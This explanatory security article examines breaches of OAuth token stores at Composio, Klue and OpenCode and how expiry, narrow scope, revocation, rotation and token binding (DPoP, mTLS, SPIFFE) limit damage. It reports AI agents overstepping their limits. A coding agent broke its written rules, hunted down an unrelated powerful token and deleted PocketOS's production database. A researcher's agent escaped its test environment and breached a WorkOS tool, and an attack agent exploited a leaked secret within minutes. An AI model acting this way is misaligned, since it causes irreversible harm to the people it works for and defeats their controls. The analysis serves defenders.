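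The attacker may also have obtained 5,241 of the API keys that Composio's customers use to call its service, which were in a cache that the attacker probably had access to. A thief with one of these keys might not need an OAuth token, because Composio would attach the right one to the request. Composio's API could also return users' access tokens in readable form if a customer had switched off masking. Composio has since removed that option.

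*The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) counts all 5,241 keys as stolen and adds them to the GitHub tokens, for a total of more than 10,000. Composio says only that the keys in the cache were more likely to have leaked than others. Kapoor also says the attacker first got in with an employee's stolen Gmail token. Composio says the attacker gained a first foothold in the monitoring tool and used stolen Gmail tokens to reach some auxiliary systems.

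The Gmail tokens were useful to the attacker because those systems used magic links, which are login links sent by email. Anyone who can read the mailbox can open the link and log in, so permission to read mail can let an attacker do whatever the account owner can do in another system. The same would apply to the employee's mail token if the attacker requested a login link in her name.

Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* describes the Vercel and Composio breaches as the same attack, in which an OAuth token gave access to a mailbox and the mailbox gave access to other systems. Attackers did use employees' Google tokens in both cases. But Vercel hasn't confirmed that attackers used login links or password resets, and the exploits against Composio's monitoring tool don't fit the pattern. The article promotes a product from Material, which also published Kapoor's account.

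Composio revoked tokens for about 100 outside services, but most services offered no way to revoke an API key, so users had to replace those keys themselves. Google refused to revoke tokens for some applications that a company's administrator had approved, and those tokens kept working. Composio says under 5% of connections could not be revoked. It asked more than 50 providers to look for exposed credentials on their side. It also warned that deleting a connection in Composio doesn't necessarily cancel the token.

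Composio also deleted all its customers' older API keys about two and a half days after the attack, which broke any application whose developer had not yet replaced its key. Until then, it restricted existing keys to network addresses the customer had recently used. Valid keys then stopped working for some customers whose addresses had changed or who were on a private network service. Okta could avoid such failures because Drift had declared its addresses beforehand.

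Some of the people affected by the Composio breach may never have heard of Composio. Hyperagent, an agent service that used Composio for its connections, learned late on 21 May that the breach had exposed a small number of its customers' GitHub tokens. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* states that Hyperagent's own systems were not affected, so a customer who checked only Hyperagent's security would have missed the weakness at Composio.

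Composio has since announced several changes, including hashed API keys and encryption keys that customers control. Composio can hash its customers' API keys because it only needs to check them. It still has to recover users' GitHub or Gmail tokens to use them, so customer-controlled encryption can only limit when it does so.

### Old credentials at Klue and OpenCode

Klue is a market intelligence platform that connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts and to Gong, a service for sales teams. In June 2026, an attacker got into Klue using a credential that the company had forgotten.

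Klue traced the breach to a credential created for a limited pilot project in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *LastPass customer data exposed through Klue supply chain attack*. NHI Mgmt Group, which quotes Klue's summary of CrowdStrike's investigation, identifies it as a GitHub access token that had already been compromised. Klue had given the token to an outside company for the pilot. On 11 June the attacker used it to add code to Klue's integration service, and the code collected customers' Salesforce access and refresh tokens. The service handled these tokens in readable form, so the attacker didn't need to break any encryption.

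Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) traces the earliest activity to 12:56 UTC that day. The attacker ran scripts that copied contacts, sales opportunities, support cases and other records. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so the scripts had to send repeated requests. They also requested whole tables that were too large or that the connection had no permission to read, which produced bursts of errors that Klue's normal software would not cause. In some customers' accounts, the attacker used refresh tokens to keep access.

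Salesforce notified Klue on 12 June, and Klue cut off Salesforce access that day. NHI Mgmt Group says Klue revoked the tokens on the morning of 12 June, while Datadog says it revoked all customers' credentials on 13 June. Both could be right if Klue dealt with Salesforce first. The stolen tokens worked for one to two days, but the credential from the pilot had worked for about four years. Extortion emails began to arrive on 16 June.

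Several security companies that use Klue lost business records. LastPass, which makes a password manager, said the attackers had obtained names, contact details and support case information but not customers' password vaults. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, reports a confirmed impact on more than a dozen organisations. Klue has not published a total. A second extortion group claimed the total was 195, but such groups benefit from exaggeration.

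Klue's chief executive, Smith, writes in *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* that the company has since limited which automated GitHub jobs can run in its build systems. This makes it harder to add code the way the attacker did. Deleting the pilot credential when the project ended would have closed this route.

OpenCode, the maker of a coding agent, runs a service called Console that lets a team share access to AI models. Console stores the team's API keys for providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and uses them for members, so individual members never see the keys. OpenCode had begun to shut down the system that failed.

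OpenCode confirmed on 17 October 2026 that it had been breached the night before, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It told affected users that someone had accessed "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning", and that stored provider keys might have leaked. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked an outside provider, but it has not said how many people that is. The coding agent has about 13 million monthly users, according to its founder, but the 1.4% applies only to Console.

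OpenCode linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on the output of another. It takes a very large number of requests, which stolen keys would bill to their owners. OpenCode has confirmed that someone accessed the old system, possibly exposing keys, but not how much anyone spent with them. It notified the model providers, but users still had to create new keys, switch their software to them and revoke the old ones.

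### The five breaches compared

| Service | What it stored | How the attacker reached it | How long the stolen credentials worked | What they permitted | What ended the access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | OAuth tokens for Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's AWS environment | At least 12 days after first known misuse | Export of customer records; reading mail in a few accounts | Revocation of all Drift tokens; at Okta, an address restriction |
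| Context.ai | OAuth tokens of AI Office Suite users | Its AWS environment; first step unconfirmed | Not published | Broad access to a Vercel employee's Google account | Not published |
| Composio | Users' OAuth tokens and API keys; customers' keys to Composio | Internal monitoring agent, then repair systems and tool environment | About eight hours for GitHub tokens; possibly two days or more for Composio keys | Access to linked accounts, mostly GitHub | Revocation of tokens and deletion of keys |
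| Klue | OAuth tokens for Salesforce, Gong and other services | GitHub token from a 2022 pilot, then added code | One to two days | Export of customer and sales records | Loss of Salesforce access, then revocation |
| OpenCode Console | API keys for AI models | Legacy system | Until revoked by each owner or provider | Model use at the owner's expense | Replacement of keys |

(The eight hours for Composio are the period in which it asked customers to check their GitHub activity, from 01:05 to 09:15 Pacific time on 21 May.)

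The attackers who breached Salesloft and Klue first gained access to each company's GitHub account and used it to reach the systems that handled customers' tokens. A company that stores tokens for others therefore has to protect its code and build systems as carefully as its database.

Revoking the stolen tokens ended the known misuse at Drift, Klue and Composio, but only after someone noticed the theft. Salesforce notified Klue, and Vercel told Context.ai about its stolen tokens. The companies that accept the tokens may be better placed to notice unusual requests than the company that lost them. But Salesforce can't tell which other tokens a thief has copied, so the integration service still has to find out what the thief accessed and inform its customers.

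Okta's address restriction is the only measure in the table that stopped a stolen token on its first use. It would probably have protected Klue's customers too, because Klue confirmed that the attacker used outside addresses. It offers less protection against an intruder like Composio's, who could run code in the environment that sends tool calls.

### Frequency and prevented attacks

These five breaches can't be used to estimate how often attackers break into token stores, because nobody publishes a count of the services that hold such tokens or of the attempts against them. Four of the five happened in 2026, which could reflect more attacks, more services worth attacking or more disclosure.

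Some thefts probably remain unknown. Context.ai investigated its intrusion in March with outside help but learned only in April that the attacker had probably also stolen OAuth tokens. If the attacker had not used one against Vercel, the theft might never have been discovered. Using a few tokens quietly is less likely to attract attention than mass copying followed by extortion emails.

Failed attacks are even harder to count. Okta found the attempts against its Salesforce account when it checked its logs because of the news about Drift. Other customers may have blocked the same attacker without checking their logs, or may have seen no reason to publish the result. Okta's report covers one company and two attacks. To measure how well address restrictions work, researchers would need to know how many Drift customers had set them up and how many of those still lost data.

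## How expiry, narrow scope and revocation limit damage

At Drift and Klue, the stolen tokens worked for days until someone revoked them. Expiry limits how long a stolen token can work, scope limits what a thief can do with it, and revocation disables it before it expires.

A thief can use a token until it expires or the service starts to refuse it, whichever comes first.

usable time = min(remaining lifetime, time until revocation takes effect)

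The time until a token expires and the time until it is revoked are both measured from the moment of theft. Revocation takes effect only when the service that holds the data refuses the token, so the time until revocation includes how long it takes to notice the theft, decide what to do and get the decision to that service.

If the thief starts at once and copies data at a steady rate, the loss is:

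amount copied = min(amount within scope, export rate × usable time)

### A stolen mailbox token

Suppose the employee's mailbox contains 48,000 messages and her company revokes the stolen credential 48 hours after the theft. The thief might have a permanent key, a one-hour access token with 40 minutes left, or the same access token plus a refresh token that lasts for months.

| Messages copied per minute | Time to copy everything | Permanent key | Access token alone | Access and refresh tokens |
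| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80 hours | 28,800 | 400 | 28,800 |
| 100 | 8 hours | 48,000 | 4,000 | 48,000 |
| 1,000 | 48 minutes | 48,000 | 40,000 | 48,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 minutes | 48,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 |

The refresh token lets the thief get new access tokens after the one-hour limit, so the thief has access for 48 hours, the same as with a permanent key.

If the attacker doesn't have the refresh token, a shorter token lifetime reduces the loss only if the token expires before he has finished. If tokens lasted 15 minutes and he stole one with ten minutes left, he would get 10,000 messages instead of 40,000 at the third rate in the table. At the fastest rate, he would still get all 40,000.

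Now suppose the token permits only reading, and only in the folder where complaints arrive, which has 1,200 messages.

| Messages copied per minute | Whole mailbox, 40 minutes left | Whole mailbox, 10 minutes left | One folder, 40 minutes left | One folder, 10 minutes left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
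| 10,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Narrow scope helps most against a thief who copies messages quickly. Limiting the token to one folder means he can take at most 1,200 messages instead of 48,000. At ten messages a minute, the limit makes no difference to how many he takes, because the token expires before he reaches the end of the folder. Read-only access also stops him from writing to her colleagues in her name. And if login links go to her main inbox, outside that folder, he can't use them to get into other systems the way the attacker at Composio did.

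Expiry still limits some of the damage after a thief has copied all the existing mail, because new mail keeps arriving. If the employee receives 200 messages a day, two more days of access give the thief another 400, and one of them may contain a password reset.

The ticket key has no expiry date, so it works until the company revokes it. If the system contains 90,000 tickets, a thief copying 1,000 a minute would have them all in an hour and a half. The assistant only needs to create tickets in the support project. If the key allowed only that, the thief could not copy any tickets, though he could still file false ones. At ten a minute, he could file 28,800 in the two days before the company revoked the key, or 400 with a token that had 40 minutes left before it expired.

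The service can also limit how fast messages are exported. A limit of 100 messages a minute would hardly affect an assistant that reads the overnight mail, but it would hold the thief with 40 minutes to 4,000 messages. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* reports that a security researcher's AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which makes login software for other companies. The tool accepted a predictable credential meant for local development. It had no limit on bulk extraction, and monitoring didn't flag the extraction. The researcher came forward and deleted the data.

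### How quickly attackers use what they find

In November 2026, Microsoft described an attack in which an AI agent began taking data five minutes after it started looking for a secret. According to *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026), written by GitGuardian, the agent searched public code on GitHub and found a client secret, the password an application uses to identify itself to an authorization server. It then signed in to Entra ID, Microsoft's login system, as that application and began copying data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store keys and passwords. One batch of requests failed because the agent had used the wrong version of the interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one, without human help.

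Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five minutes come from one observed case, not an average. They are also counted from the start of the search, so the secret may have been public for much longer. GitGuardian's article links the case to ARTEX, an open-source program published in July 2026 whose AI agents plan and carry out tests of a system's defences. As Cybersecurity360's *Artex* interprets it, Microsoft attributes the case to agentic software in general.

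Other published times cover different parts of an attack. Google investigated an attack in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, needed almost three hours to get from its first attempts to privileged access, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Storm-0940 was guessing passwords and made more than 151,000 failed attempts along the way, whereas the agent in the five-minute case had a working secret.

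An attacker who needs five minutes to begin can still copy data for 35 minutes with an access token that has 40 minutes left. Shorter-lived access tokens would not have helped in Microsoft's case because the agent had the client secret. Like a refresh token, the secret can be used to obtain new access tokens until it expires or someone revokes it.

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted keys to measure how soon attackers use leaked ones. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that they published 300 copies of a common web server as Docker images, which are packages containing a program and everything it needs to run. Each image contained keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. They didn't advertise the images.

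The first 100 images all went to Docker Hub, the largest of the eight public registries in the study. The fastest call with an AWS key came 7.86 seconds after publication, and the median first call came after 51 seconds. Attackers used 93% of the AWS keys within five minutes and all of them within 15. The registry's download counter runs five to six minutes late, so an owner watching it would usually have seen the first download only after an attacker had used the key.

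These times probably don't apply to a key in a private log or a conversation history. Docker Hub publishes a list of its newest images, which bots can monitor continuously. Almost every bot used its first call to look up which AWS account the key belonged to, not to steal anything, and about half of the network addresses did nothing more.

The OpenAI keys were abused more slowly. After a few test calls, they went unused for weeks. About a month after the last image, someone sent 143 requests with one key in under 24 hours and used up its balance. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that thieves test keys, then leave them idle until they can sell them. A one-hour expiry would have prevented such resale, but it would not have stopped any of the first calls to AWS.

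In a later round, Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis restricted what some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys could do. Nobody used a restricted key to make a call that consumed paid model capacity, and the researchers infer that the bots can recognise restricted keys. This is direct evidence that narrow scope can deter thieves as well as limit what they can do, at least when they want to resell computing time and have plenty of other keys to choose from. An attacker who wants one company's mail has less reason to abandon a restricted credential for another target.

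### How long leaked keys stay valid

Many owners never revoke a leaked key. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, published in August 2026, reports a test of 10,616 AWS keys that had become public in the previous four years. All of them worked when the company's scanners first found them, and 88% still worked on 10 August 2026.

AWS disclosed the creation date of 2,903 of the working keys. Their median age was 1,831 days, or about five years. Truffle Security doesn't say how long ago the keys leaked. Only 13.7% of them had a newer key alongside, as each would if its owner had begun to replace it.

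The 768 keys in the title gave full control of a company's AWS account. But the typical key in the test belonged to an abandoned experiment, and among accounts whose spending the team could see, the median July bill was three cents. Truffle Security sells a tool for examining leaked keys. It had complete credentials for only a sixth of its collection, so it could retest only those keys. GitGuardian's retest of secrets from 2022, which covers many other services, had similar results.

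Owners sometimes leave keys in place even after a warning. AWS had already flagged 929 of the keys in Truffle Security's test as exposed and attached a quarantine policy, which restricts what a key can do without disabling it. At least 112 of those warnings were three or more years old. An AWS spokesperson told ITPro, in *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026), that the policies reduce customers' risk "without disrupting their IT environment". AWS can't tell whether a customer's shop or payroll depends on an exposed key, so it narrows the key's scope and leaves revocation to the owner.

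Larger companies can also fail to replace stolen secrets. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that an attacker used stolen Microsoft secrets in May 2026 to publish malicious software packages. Microsoft removed the packages but apparently did not replace the secrets, and the attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 repositories.

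Deleting a secret from the current files doesn't revoke it either. In a test by GitGuardian, an ARTEX agent found eight of nine credentials planted in a repository in every run in which it investigated. One was an AWS key that the next saved change had removed, but Git, which tracks changes, keeps the earlier version.

OAuth grants can also outlast their purpose, and a grant may even remain valid after the employee who approved it leaves. In a survey by the security company Material, which wrote about it for The Hacker News, 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor their grants at scale and another 33% relied on manual checks such as spreadsheets. Material sells such monitoring, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

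### Why a revoked token may still work

The mail tool server can check a self-contained token without sending a request to the authorization server. But if the company revokes the token, only the authorization server records the change. The tool server doesn't check those records, so it keeps accepting the token until it expires.

RFC 7662, an Internet standard from 2015, defines token introspection, a way for a tool server to check whether a token is still valid. The tool server sends the token to the authorization server and proves its own identity, so that strangers can't use the same service to test stolen tokens. If the "active" field in the reply is true, the reply may also include the user, the scope and the expiry time. If it is false, the tool server refuses the request.

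Introspection adds a network request to each tool call. To save time, the tool server can cache the answer for a few minutes, but a revoked token may then keep working for that long.

Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, the tool server subscribes to a stream of security events, and the authorization server sends it a signed message when something changes. The related Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines events for a revoked session and a changed credential. If the tool server receives a message that the employee's sessions ended at 09:10, it can refuse every token issued to her before then. It can still verify ordinary requests by itself.

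Suppose a thief steals a token at 09:00, 40 minutes before it expires, and copies 1,000 messages a minute. The company revokes the token at 09:10.

| How the tool server checks | Last possible use | Messages copied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature and expiry only | 09:40 | 40,000 |
| Introspection on every call | 09:10 | 10,000 |
| Introspection, with answers kept for five minutes | 09:15 | Up to 15,000 |
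| Shared signal that takes 30 seconds | 09:10:30 | 10,500 |

At 10,000 messages a minute, the thief would have the whole mailbox before 09:05, so all four rows would show 48,000. Faster checks help only if someone notices the theft in time, and assuming they notice within ten minutes is optimistic, since it took days at Drift and Klue.

Current attack agents may be easier to notice than a patient human thief. ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and its rapid retries and bursts of varied requests stand out in logs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in November 2026 that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warned that later ones may not. To revoke a token within minutes, a company needs software that acts on such patterns without waiting for a person. That software will sometimes cut off a busy but legitimate agent.

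Shared signals also work only if both the sending and receiving services support them, and the receiving service's operator decides how to respond. A company can arrange both the support and the response on tool servers it runs, but its mail provider decides how quickly a revoked mailbox token stops working.

Revocation covers one credential at a time. A thief who used the employee's token to create another key, or found one in her mail, has a second credential that must expire or be revoked separately. GitGuardian therefore advises companies to look for keys, accounts and permissions that an identity created while its secret was exposed.

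### How rotation detects a copied refresh token

Refresh tokens are a harder problem because they have to be long-lived. Under refresh-token rotation, the authorization server accepts each refresh token once and returns a new one with every new access token. It also records which tokens came from the same login. If the server receives a refresh token that has already been used, two parties must have had it.

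Suppose a thief copies refresh token A from the employee's AI application at 09:00, just after the application obtained it.

1. At 09:20 the thief presents A. The authorization server gives him an access token and refresh token B.
2. At 10:00 the application's own access token expires, so it presents A.
3. The server has already accepted A once. It can't tell which of the two is the thief, so it refuses the request and revokes B and every other refresh token from that login.
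4. The application asks the employee to log in again.

If the application had renewed first, the thief's attempt with A would have set off the same response and gained him nothing.

Even with rotation, the thief could use B at 09:59 to get one more access token, which would work until 10:59 at a tool server that checks only the signature and expiry. He has about two hours of access, compared with 48 hours in the first table. That is a large improvement against a slow thief, but not against one who needs only five minutes.

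Detection also depends on the application trying to renew its access after the theft. If the employee's assistant runs only on weekday mornings, a thief who takes the newest refresh token on Friday afternoon has until Monday before anything looks wrong. If she has stopped using the assistant, the application may never present its old refresh token, and the theft may go undetected. An intruder who can keep reading the application's storage can also avoid this kind of detection by taking each new access token as it arrives and leaving the renewals to the application.

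A lost network reply can cause a false alarm. If the server replaces token A with token B but the application never receives B, the application's second attempt with A looks like theft. To allow for this, some servers accept the old token for a few seconds after replacing it, but a thief can also use it during that time.

The Model Context Protocol requires refresh token rotation for public clients, such as desktop applications, which can't keep a client secret. An application on a company's server usually has to present a client secret along with its refresh token, so a copied token alone is useless. That protection fails if an intruder takes both, and a company may well store them on the same systems.

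### Short lifetimes and the component that issues tokens

If a company limited its access tokens to five minutes, some component would have to keep obtaining new ones. To do that, it would need something that lasts longer, such as a refresh token, a client secret or the right to request tokens from another program. A thief who wanted access for more than five minutes would target that component.

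The breaches at Klue and Composio fit this pattern, and so does the Codex case.

The authorization server is the most valuable target because it holds the private key that signs self-contained tokens. Anyone who copies that key can forge tokens for any user, with any scope and any expiry date. The server has no record of these tokens, so a revocation list won't include them. Introspection would expose them, provided the server looks up each token in its records and doesn't merely verify the signature. Otherwise the operator has to replace the signing key, which invalidates everyone's tokens at once.

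Cloud providers can store the longer-lived credential themselves. Microsoft recommends managed identities, which let programs on its cloud platform get tokens without developers storing a secret in the code. With a managed identity, the agent in the five-minute case would have found no secret on GitHub. A thief can still request tokens in the program's name, but only while he can run code on the machine.

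It is still worthwhile to shift the attacker's target from access tokens to the component that issues them. An access token passes through the application, the tool server and sometimes their logs, and a copy could leak from any of them. The issuing component can run on its own machine with few users and close monitoring. However, an intruder who compromises it may gain access to every account it serves, whereas a stolen access token might expose one mailbox for an hour.

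### The PocketOS deletion

A credential with excessive scope can cause damage even if nobody steals it. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, kept its production database at the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, the PocketOS founder's coding agent deleted the database.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of an incident involving Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

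Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted the deletion of any volume. The agent sent one request, Railway's interface required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the volume's backups. The newest other copy PocketOS had was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings.

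*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply by Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane about the request and that the token was too powerful, but disagrees about whether he could have chosen a weaker one. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, optionally limited to a single environment. He says the right scope existed, but concedes that the set-up page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token.

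The disagreement narrows if "scope" covers both places and actions. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab describes none as permitting only domain changes. If Crane needed to manage production domains, a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the volume. Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications.

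Crane had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions, and the agent broke them. Afterwards it produced the "confession" in his title, a list of the rules it had violated. A language model can write such a list from the record of what happened, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The token's permissions better explain why the request succeeded.

Revocation could not have helped, since nobody can react to an unexpected request in nine seconds. A one-hour expiry might have helped, because the token had been left in a file after its original job and would probably have expired before the agent found it.

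Railway recovered the data from its own disaster backups, and Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's post of 27 April confirming the recovery. Railway also changed its interface so that every deletion takes effect after 48 hours and the customer can undo it until then, as was already the case in the dashboard. This kind of delay protects against both stolen tokens and mistaken agents, but only for actions that a service can undo, which doesn't include copying a mailbox.

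### What short-lived and narrow tokens cost

A client can use narrow scope only where the service offers it. Gmail's permissions, for example, distinguish reading from sending but don't confine an application to one folder, so Gmail could not issue the 1,200-message token in the example. The tool server could instead restrict the assistant to the complaints folder. That would also restrict a thief who copied the token for the tool server, but not one who took the mailbox token from the server.

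Some tasks last longer than a token. The employee might ask the assistant to work through a year of complaints overnight, a six-hour job. If the assistant's one-hour token expires after it opens a ticket but before it records having done so, restarting the task without checking for existing tickets will create a duplicate. Giving the assistant a refresh token avoids the interruption, but it then holds a credential that works for a long time. The orchestration layer can instead keep the refresh token and give the assistant a series of short-lived access tokens. An injected instruction can then reach at most the current access token, but the orchestration layer becomes the component to attack.

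Narrow tokens can also lead to more permission requests. If the assistant asks to read on Monday, to send on Tuesday and to use a second folder on Wednesday, the employee has to judge each request and may start to approve them by habit. An administrator can approve common combinations of permissions in advance, but some tokens will then permit more than a given task needs.

Revoking or replacing a credential can interrupt work. Before a company replaces a key, someone has to find every program that uses it, or those programs will stop. The company has to weigh a possible theft against a certain outage, which helps explain why so many old keys still work. Giving each program its own credential makes the choice easier, because revoking one stops only the program that uses it.

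Short lifetimes also make everything depend on the issuer. If applications renew their tokens at evenly spread times, the share that will need a new one during an outage is:

share affected = min(1, length of outage ÷ token lifetime)

A 30-minute outage of the authorization server cuts off about 2% of applications with 24-hour tokens, half of those with one-hour tokens, and all of those with five-minute tokens. Five-minute tokens must also be renewed 12 times as often as one-hour tokens.

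If a tool server uses introspection, asking the authorization server on every call whether a token is still valid, an authorization server outage stops work unless the tool server accepts tokens it can't check. Accepting them keeps the assistant running, but an attacker who can overload the authorization server could then keep using a token the company has already revoked. The tool server can limit this risk by allowing only searches during an outage and refusing to send or delete anything until it can check tokens again.

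## Binding a token to its holder

A thief can use a copied token within its scope until it expires or is revoked. A sender-constrained token works only if the sender proves that it holds a key belonging to the party the token was issued to, so a thief who copies the token without the key can't use it. Okta's restriction on which IP addresses could use its Drift token had a similar effect when the token was stolen.

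### DPoP step by step

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues), published in 2023 as RFC 9449, defines an extension to OAuth that relies on a key pair. A program signs messages with its private key, and anyone with the public key can verify the signatures but can't produce them. The employee's AI application would use DPoP as follows.

1. The application generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
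2. When it exchanges the authorization code for a token, it attaches a proof, a short signed message that includes the public key.
3. The authorization server verifies the signature and writes a fingerprint of the public key (a SHA-256 hash) into the access token. It labels the token "DPoP" instead of "Bearer".
4. For every request to the mail tool server, the application signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
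5. The tool server checks the token, the proof and the match between them.

The proof for a mail search at 09:30 might contain these fields.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| jwk | The public key | The key that verifies this proof |
| htm | POST | The request method |
| htu | mail-tools.example/mcp | The address of the request |
| iat | 1791365400 | Created at 09:30 UTC on 7 October 2026 |
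| jti | A random string | An identifier for this proof only |
| ath | A hash of the access token | The token that the proof accompanies |

The tool server checks that the request has exactly one proof, in the right format. It verifies the signature with the public key in the proof, compares the proof's method and address with those of the request, and rejects the proof if it is too old. It then hashes the access token and compares the result with the proof's "ath" field. Finally, it compares the fingerprint of the public key with the fingerprint in the token.

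A thief who has only the token fails the fingerprint comparison. He can generate his own key pair and sign a valid proof, but his public key has a different fingerprint. He can't change the fingerprint in a self-contained token without invalidating the authorization server's signature.

The token hash matters when an application uses one key for several employees' tokens. Without the hash, someone who captured a proof sent with one employee's token could use that proof with a colleague's token.

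A proof doesn't cover the body of the request. In MCP, all of a server's tool calls normally go to one address, so a proof captured from a mail search would also fit a request to send mail. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect the body and want servers to accept a proof only briefly, preferably for seconds or minutes. As with transaction tokens, a server can also refuse repeated proofs if its machines share a record of the identifiers of proofs already used.

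Binding also fails if the receiving server doesn't check it. A tool server that doesn't support DPoP would probably ignore the fingerprint and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. For desktop applications and other public clients, the authorization server can still bind just the refresh token, because it checks refresh tokens itself. In the mailbox example from the previous section, this would cut the thief's access from 48 hours to the 40 minutes left on the access token.

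An application can also identify its key when it opens the login page, so that only the holder of that key can exchange the authorization code. This helps if the code and the PKCE verifier leak together, but not if an attacker starts the flow himself, as in the attacks on open registration, because he would identify his own key.

### Certificate-bound tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705, Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes an older method, which binds a token to the certificate the client uses for its encrypted connection. In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server puts the fingerprint of the client's certificate in the token, and the tool server accepts the token only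 over a connection that uses the same certificate.

| | DPoP | Certificate-bound token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token contains a fingerprint of | The public key | The client's certificate |
| The client proves possession | With a signed message for each request | When it opens the connection |
| The proof covers | Method, address and token | The connection, including request bodies |
| If the client renews its certificate | No effect while the key stays the same | It needs new tokens |

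Certificates are harder to introduce. The tool server has to request one before it receives the token, which arrives only after the connection is open. Many companies also end the encrypted connection at a proxy in front of the tool server. The proxy must then pass on the certificate details securely, and Campbell and colleagues leave the method to the operator. Web browsers typically interrupt the user to ask which certificate to use, which is one reason DPoP suits browser applications.

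### Workload identity and SPIFFE

A mail tool server that generates a key pair still has to prove its identity to other systems. Workload identity does this by checking the running program, so a company doesn't need to install a secret that could leak.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. With SPIRE, the mail tool server would get its identity as follows.

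1. A SPIRE agent (an ordinary program, not an AI agent) runs on each machine. It proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
2. The mail tool server starts and asks the local SPIRE agent for an identity, without presenting a password or key.
3. The SPIRE agent asks the operating system or container platform about the program that is calling, such as its user account and the image it started from.
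4. If the answers match an entry that an administrator has registered, the tool server receives a certificate in its registered name and a private key.
5. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and the SPIRE agent renews it automatically.

The tool server can use this certificate to open mutual TLS connections and obtain certificate-bound tokens. Those tokens stop working when the server switches to its next certificate, even if they haven't expired, so it has to request new tokens at least as often as it gets new certificates.

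These checks establish which program is running but not whether an attacker has taken control of it. Someone who can run code as the mail tool server can also request its certificate. An attacker with the victim's workload identity could therefore still use a stolen token against Dantuluri and Sundi's broker.

Engineers from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta want to use workload identity for agents. Their draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), combines an existing workload identity architecture with OAuth instead of defining a new protocol. The draft is informational, so it would give advice rather than set a standard.

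### Three ways to steal the mailbox token

If the mail service supports DPoP and has bound the employee's mailbox token to a key that the mail tool server holds, how well the binding protects the token depends on what the attacker can reach.

| What the attacker has | Bearer token | Bound token, key in a file | Bound token, key in hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A token copied from a log | Works | Fails | Fails |
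| A copy of the tool server's files | Works | Works | Fails, except with proofs made in advance |
| Control of the running tool server | Works | Works | Works while he has control |

A log that records request headers may contain both the token and the proof. The proof has normally expired by the time the thief reads the log, and he can't sign another. He might still be able to use the token if he reads the log within seconds and the mail service accepts repeated proofs.

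If an attacker copies the tool server's files and the private key is among them, he can sign as many proofs as he likes on his own computer. The token is then no safer than a bearer token. A company can prevent this by generating the key in a security chip or a separate signing device that signs messages but never releases the key.

A thief who can run code on the machine can still use the chip to sign proofs, including proofs with future times for use elsewhere. If each request returns 100 messages, he would need 480 proofs to retrieve all 48,000 messages in the mailbox. The proofs would work only until the token expires, because each contains that token's hash. Fett and colleagues describe a stronger defence, in which the mail service sends the client an unpredictable value, called a nonce, and requires it in later proofs. The thief can't prepare those proofs before the service issues the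 nonce.

The refresh token needs separate protection. DPoP doesn't bind the refresh tokens of applications that authenticate to the authorization server, because that server already requires the right client to present them. If the mail tool server authenticates with a client secret stored in its files, a thief can take the secret and the refresh token, generate his own key pair, and obtain new access tokens bound to it, even if the tool server's DPoP key is kept in hardware. To prevent this, the tool server would also have to authenticate with a key that he can't copy, for example through mutual TLS.

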